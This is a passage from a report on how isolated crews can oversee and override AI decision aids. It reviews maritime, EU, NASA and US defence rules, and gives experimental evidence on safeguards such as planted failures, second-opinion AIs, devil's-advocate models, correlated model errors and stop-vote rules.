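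But the Code also states that the same people should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software without risk to the task. Keeping one person ready around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 42 hours for each member of a crew of four, before anyone does other work. Owners may want automation partly so they can employ fewer people, but each person they remove leaves the rest with more hours to cover.

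The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that provides a system to supply it in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but it does not mention fatigue. In Skitka's experiment, teaching people about the bias reduced only commission errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn about over-reliance, but it can't control how well a crew sleeps.

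The organisation that uses the system has more control over such things. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A generous reading of "support" could include enough sleep and a second person on watch, but the text does not specify either.

NASA's override requirement ensures that the spacecraft has a manual control, but it can be met even if everyone who can use that control is exhausted. The policy section of the US directive calls for trained operators, clear displays and simple procedures for switching functions off, but does not mention rest.

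### Whether the supervisor is free to disagree

All four rules deal with conflicts between a person or crew and a machine. They are less helpful when the people disagree among themselves.

The MASS Code puts one master in charge at any given time and preserves the master's overriding authority. If people are on board, the master must be on board too. This should prevent the confusion that might arise in a crew with no accepted leader, and it works well if the master spots the error. The Code also gives everyone responsible for managing the ship's autonomous operation the means to intervene, so the master need not be the only one who can. But its chapter on manning does not explain what a junior officer should do when the master has looked at the evidence and decided to trust the software.

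The Code's less conspicuous provision on sharing alerts may help more. When someone silences or acknowledges an alarm at one workstation, the other relevant workstations should show that they did, and the master should receive alerts at all times. On the *Royal Majesty*, the master relied on the second officer's word that he had seen the buoy. Under the Code, a colleague could at least see which warnings the officer had dismissed, though not problems the software had never flagged.

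The Code also defines "override" more narrowly than this report usually does. It means taking over control of a function, so refusing a recommendation doesn't count. The definition therefore includes the last step, doing the job by hand, and a crew that stopped the navigation system but no longer knew how to steer would not have overridden it.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard the system "in any particular situation", and Article 26 requires that they have the authority to do so. These rules would protect the fourth astronaut if the crew had named her as the overseer, but they would give her no more standing than before if the overseer were the commander.

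The EU Act does have one rule for several overseers. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum work. Separate confirmation matters because adding a second person alone made no clear difference in Skitka's experiment. Applied to the scrubber, the rule would require at least two people to check the data for themselves before anyone shut the unit down. It would not give the fourth astronaut a veto, since the other three could supply both confirmations.

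The US directive gives both commanders and operators a part in judging the use of force. Its policy section does not cover what happens if an operator thinks the commander is wrong. In a military unit, the commander would normally prevail. This is reasonable if the commander knows more than the operator, but dangerous if the commander has only accepted the computer's label.

### Whether help is within reach

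The MASS Code comes closest to addressing the possibility that help cannot be reached. Under the Code, companies should have procedures for contacting people on shore in an emergency, and the ship should monitor the quality of its link to the remote control centre. If that link fails, the ship may have to enter a *fallback state*, a condition its designers chose and tested beforehand.

A fallback state could also help a crew that can't agree, because its members could choose it without deciding who was right. This works only if a safe fallback state exists. A ship in open water may be able to slow down and wait, but the four astronauts can't wait long because the carbon dioxide keeps rising. Article 14 has the same limitation. It calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings the AI "to a halt in a safe state", but stopping the AI would not fix the scrubber.

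The US directive requires senior officials outside the team to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they are fielded. But it exempts some weapons that select and engage targets under an operator's supervision. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* compares that kind of supervision to having a person "on the loop" rather than in it. The exemption covers the defence of bases and crewed vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. These systems still go through testing and ordinary approvals. However, the exemption applies in conditions like those the Patriot crew faced, so a supervisor with very little chance to ask anyone may be using a weapon that never went through the senior officials' review.

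Software changes may also require outside review. Under the directive, a weapon with substantially different algorithms may need a new senior review. Under the MASS Code, an update that could affect a system's stability may call for another survey of the ship. A polar crew that received a new version of its AI in July would have no inspector on site until the first flight of spring. The crew could refuse the update, but might then keep a version with a known fault.

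After the voyage, investigators can look at the records. The MASS Code calls for ships to log enough detail to reconstruct what the software decided, and to keep the data for at least 30 days. That is probably enough to explain a collision, but it may not be enough to detect trust drift, which could take a whole winter to develop. If a station kept only the minimum, it would have records of just the last month of a crew's eight-month stay, and nobody could find out when the crew had stopped checking.

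## Safeguards that might stand in for outside appeal, and the evidence for each

A crew that cannot consult outsiders can try substitutes such as a second AI, training on planted errors, or a rule about who may stop the system. Many such safeguards make people more suspicious of the AI without making them better at telling its good advice from its bad advice.

In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. More detailed advice and explanations changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect advice. If the four versions of the experiment were the same size, the published figures imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time, and that people rejected 39% of its incorrect advice and 28% of its correct advice.

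Extra suspicion can still be worthwhile if a wrong action could kill the crew and a pause would do little harm. If pausing is dangerous, the added suspicion may do more harm than good.

### An AI that argues with the AI

Groups sometimes ask a member to play devil's advocate. In a crew that lives together, that person may object half-heartedly to avoid annoying the others. A language model could take the role instead, since it has no friendships to protect.

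Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested a language model as a devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 online groups. The groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each member made a private prediction, saw an AI's prediction and then joined a discussion. In 96 of the groups, the language model argued against either the AI or the majority. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

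Of the four versions of the dissenter, only the one that replied throughout and argued against the AI made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no dissenter. The result only just reached significance (p = 0.047), which is weak evidence given that the study tested four versions. None of them significantly reduced how often groups accepted the AI's wrong predictions. Accuracy also improved mainly on the kinds of case the AI had trained on. There was no reliable benefit on unfamiliar cases, where the AI was right only 37.5% of the time, although unfamiliar faults are where a crew would need the most help.

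The people in the most accurate condition rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than people without a dissenter did (3.8 versus 4.4 out of 5). Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant arguing was uncomfortable. Some participants stopped listening when the dissenter repeated itself, and one wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". Strangers can put up with that for one session, but a crew in its sixth month might switch the dissenter off.

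If a dissenter objects to every recommendation, its objection alone is not evidence that a recommendation is wrong. The objection helps only if it points to something the crew can check, such as the diagnosis's assumption that the flow sensor is working. The experiment used GPT-3.5. A current model would probably find better objections, but it could also make a more convincing case against a correct diagnosis.

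### A second opinion

In the first experiment in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them. Those who also saw another person's judgement of each review followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their accuracy did not change significantly, and they took longer. A second experiment, with 516 people, had similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

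These participants may not have weighed the evidence much. Their median time for the whole first experiment was 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words, so many were probably comparing the two labels instead of reading the text. An astronaut with two conflicting diagnoses, by contrast, has a strong reason to inspect the valve.

In a third experiment, some of the 336 participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked accepted wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. They may have been more careful to begin with, although the researchers compared them with similar people who didn't have the option. Offering a second opinion on request is therefore promising, but a crew member who has no doubts won't ask for one.

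In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. The participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters wanted to meet again. In two of the three tasks, people were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one. Advice from five AIs was not significantly better than advice from one in any task.

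The table covers three-AI panels and cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the panel's majority.

| | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong** | | |
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |
| **Switched when the majority was right** | | |
| Income | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% |
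| Dating | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more likely to stand by a correct answer, and much less likely to accept a correction. Some of the difference may be due to case difficulty, because the AIs' disagreements arose naturally, probably on harder cases. When a panel of five split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

In the experiment reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), unanimous AI panels were usually right, so following them was mostly sensible. AI advice misled question-answering teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer, but this rose to more than 10% when the AIs agreed on the same wrong answer. A second AI can also entrench a team's own mistake. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time.

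### Whether a second AI is independent

A second AI adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also found strong overlap among the most accurate models, even across companies. Choosing two highly accurate models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

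A standard formula converts overlapping judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Hossain and colleagues' ten AI judges had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

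Suppose a crew has two AIs, each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, the second would be right in 95% of the cases where the first was wrong. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, it would be right in only about 58% of those cases. That correlation comes from AIs that judged text, so it could be higher or lower for AIs diagnosing life-support faults.

Even a model with different training will make the same mistake if it reads the same broken sensor. On the *Royal Majesty*, the alarm that compared two position estimates did not sound because both estimates used the same compass and speed readings. For the crew with the scrubbers, a hand-held flow meter might be a more useful check than a second AI.

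### Training on planted failures

Crews can also practise with an AI that is set up to make mistakes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 23 engineering students on the simulated life-support system (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*). The experimenters warned all the students that the automated aid could fail. For about half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training.

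In the test later that day, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. Among students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had encountered missed faults in training. At the next fault the aid missed, the figures were 22% and 18%, apparently because the first group had by then also seen the aid fail. The groups were tiny (the percentages imply 8 students out of 10 and 2 out of 11), but the difference at the first miss is large enough to be hard to attribute to chance.

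The training did not reduce the other kind of error, following wrong advice. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely between alarms. A crew would therefore need to practise with both silent failures and wrong advice.

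*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that in the experiment with 88 students, seeing one early wrong diagnosis made people much less likely to follow a later wrong one. The early failure came during the working session, not in training, so an early mistake on a real mission might have the same benefit if the crew noticed it and survived.

Lowering people's expectations alone seems to achieve less. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, studied 30 teams that flew a simulated drone. Each team had two participants and a researcher posing as an AI pilot. Ten teams were told in training that the pilot was still in development and prone to malfunctions. After it had failed several times, these teams trusted it more than the other teams did, as measured by a single question, but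 they recovered from its failures no more often than teams with ordinary training.

Another ten teams trained with a pilot that shared information promptly and asked for whatever it needed. They recovered from more of the pilot's later failures than the ordinary teams did. Johnson and colleagues had expected this training to help with equipment failures instead, so the finding needs to be replicated. In one failure, the pilot flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. To recover, the team had to alert an outside intelligence desk, which an isolated team could not do.

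Planted errors could continue after training, as similar tests do in airport security. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts pictures of weapons into some X-ray images of passengers' bags, a practice many countries require. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners who spot a fake learn immediately that it was one, and those whose monthly scores fall too low have to retrain. On a spacecraft, the AI could occasionally make a deliberately wrong recommendation and reveal the error before anyone acted on it.

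Planted errors would also help a crew estimate how many real errors it is missing. If it catches 6 of 10 planted errors and has noticed 3 real ones, the best guess is 3 / 0.6 = 5 real errors, so 2 went unseen. The estimate would correct the trust drift that comes from counting unnoticed errors as successes. It is very rough with so few errors, and too low if the planted ones are easier to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some of the airport images look unrealistic, which could make them less useful. A crew might also dismiss a real error as another test, so planted errors should never appear during an emergency.

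### Judging first, practising by hand and naming a checker

If crew members write down their own diagnoses before they see the AI's, the AI can't influence those diagnoses. In the logic-puzzle experiment, teams that talked before they considered the chatbot's advice showed less automation bias but rejected more of its correct advice. Lu and colleagues note the same trade-off for "cognitive forcing", procedures that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. The experiments with the artificial dissenter and the AI panels can't show how much judging first helps, because every participant judged first.

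The four astronauts could spend five of their 30 minutes on this procedure, but a crew with only one minute would not have time for it. Having everyone write down a diagnosis before the commander speaks would also put the fourth astronaut's doubt about the flow sensor on record, so she would not have to raise it against three people who had already agreed.

Manual practice helps a crew with the last step of an override, which is running the system by hand. Bainbridge (1983) argued that when people have to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual and a lighter workload. A crew that has just rejected its AI's diagnosis is likely to have less skill and a heavier workload. If life support needed hour-long practice sessions every month, as often as the docking simulator did in Antarctica, a crew of four would spend four person-hours a month on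 them. Practising on the real scrubbers could cause the emergency the crew is preparing for, so a simulator is safer.

Putting one person in charge of checking the AI should reduce social loafing, but the title alone may not be enough, since formally holding pilots accountable had no significant effect. The other crew members may also check less carefully. Suppose each of four crew members independently has a 30% chance of noticing an error, which gives the crew a 76% chance. If naming a checker raises that person's chance to 50% but lowers each of the others' to 10%, the crew's chance falls to 64%. If the others stay at 30%, it rises to 83%. The role might still help a junior member question the AI, because doing so would be part of the job and not a challenge to the commander.

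### Outside review after the fact

Engineers on Earth can't rescue a crew that has half an hour to act, but they can find mistakes the crew never noticed, such as the five hidden errors in the earlier example of trust drift. A monthly review could find such mistakes even if the answer took days to arrive.

The reviewers could check a random sample of the AI's recommendations. If the AI makes 300 a month and 15 are wrong, a sample of 50 has a better than 90% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones, though the reviewers still have to recognise it. They would need the sensor readings and a record of what the AI did, as well as its reports. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an AI agent's errors by reviewing its output alone. It also calls for supervision while the agent is working, which a delayed review can't provide.

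Ground teams have long analysed spacecraft data, but that is only indirect evidence for this safeguard. A proper test would involve telling some crews about the errors reviewers had found and measuring whether those crews then checked the AI more carefully. The review could also backfire, because a crew that thinks mission control is using the logs to grade them may explain less in their messages, much as the crews in Moscow came to report fewer problems. Reviewers could reduce that risk by sending the crew a list of the AI's mistakes without scoring the people who missed them.

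### Monitoring fatigue and contact

Sleep monitors could help a crew choose who should check an important diagnosis, and records of who spends time with whom might reveal a split before crew members stop listening to each other. Neither would fix the fatigue or division it detected. Researchers have collected both kinds of data at polar stations, but to study the crews rather than to improve their oversight of an AI.

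The loss of privacy is severe for people who can't go home at the end of the day. At Concordia, some crew members deliberately left their proximity sensors off. A contact record can show who has been confiding in whom, which is dangerous information in a crew that has started to suspect gossip.

Fatigue scores could weaken dissent. A commander who can see that the fourth astronaut slept for four hours can easily dismiss her doubt as tiredness. That could be a serious mistake, because sleepy students in the Berlin experiment checked the aid's diagnoses at least as well as rested students did. It would be safer to show each person only their own score and let them ask a rested colleague to repeat the check.

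### How many people it should take to stop the AI

A crew also needs to decide in advance how many members must agree before they stop the AI. Suppose each of four people independently has a 30% chance of catching a real error and a 5% chance of objecting to a correct recommendation. If each person objects with probability *p*, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − (1 − *p*)^4. The chance that at least two object is that figure minus 4*p*(1 − *p*)^3, the chance that exactly one objects.

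The last two columns assume 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

| Who can stop the AI | Chance of catching an error | Chance of a false alarm | Errors caught, out of 50 | Needless stops, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 76% | 18.5% | 38 | 176 |
| Any two together | 35% | 1.4% | 17 | 13 |
| Any three together | 8% | 0.05% | 4 | about 0.5 |

If stopping the AI required a three-to-one vote, 46 of the 50 errors would get through. Letting any one member stop it would catch most of the errors but also cause 176 needless stops. At ten recommendations a day, that is nearly two needless stops a day, and colleagues might soon lose patience with whoever kept objecting.

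The best rule depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless stop. Letting one person order a stop, rather than requiring two to agree, catches about 20.6 more errors but adds about 163 needless stops. This is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about eight times as harmful as a needless stop. Requiring two people is best when a missed error is between about one and eight times as harmful, and requiring three is best below that.

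If the AI recommends venting a tank and the venting can safely wait ten minutes, one person should be able to stop it. If the AI is steering a landing craft close to the ground, stopping it could be as deadly as the error, so more of the crew should have to agree. The number who must agree also depends on how reliable the AI is. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a missed error would have to be about 41 times as harmful as a needless stop to justify letting one person stop the AI.

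The 5% false-alarm rate may be optimistic. The results in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* imply that people object to 39% of wrong advice and 28% of correct advice. At those rates, letting any one person stop the AI would catch 86% of errors but block 73% of correct recommendations. Requiring two people would catch 51% and block 31%. The participants were not trained crews working with their own equipment, but a crew should still measure its false-alarm rate in training before choosing a rule.

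The choice of rule makes no difference if all four people rely on the same display and always reach the same conclusion. It would matter more if they used separate instruments and each wrote down a diagnosis privately.

A crew could combine the rules by letting any one person pause an action that can safely wait, but requiring two people to cancel the action. During the pause, the others would look at the data themselves. The fourth astronaut could delay the scrubber's shutdown by five minutes without permission, although carbon dioxide would keep rising while the crew tested the sensor. She would still have to persuade one colleague to cancel the shutdown, but she would have a test result to show them.

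### Which safeguards have the best evidence

The table ranks the safeguards by how strong the evidence is that they help a crew override an AI when it is wrong. The order is a judgement, especially in the middle.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training on planted failures | Randomised experiments on simulated life support | Protects only against the kind of failure practised |
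| 2. Regular manual practice | Skill tests in Antarctica | Takes crew time, and helps only after the decision to override |
| 3. Second opinions and AI panels | Several large experiments | People also reject more correct advice |
| 4. Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Small experiments with mixed results | Takes time in an emergency |
| 5. An artificial dissenter | One experiment, with a borderline result | Causes friction |
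| 6. A named checker | Links between feeling responsible and making fewer errors | The others may relax |
| 7. Outside review of logs | Reasoning from how trust drifts | Arrives too late for urgent faults |
| 8. A stop rule | Arithmetic with assumed rates | Causes needless stops |
| 9. Monitoring fatigue and contact | Data from polar crews, with no test of oversight | Invades privacy |

Teaching people about automation bias would also come near the top, although in Skitka's experiment it reduced only commission errors.

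Manual practice is the only safeguard in the table whose target skill has been tested in an isolated crew, and that test involved docking a spacecraft, not taking over from an AI. Polar crews have also worn sleep and contact monitors, but nobody used the data to decide who should check a machine. The evidence for planted failures, second opinions and the artificial dissenter comes from students and online participants who were not living in isolation. A stop rule is low in the table because it lacks a direct test, but it is very easy to try. A crew could adopt one before launch and record every stop, including the needless ones.
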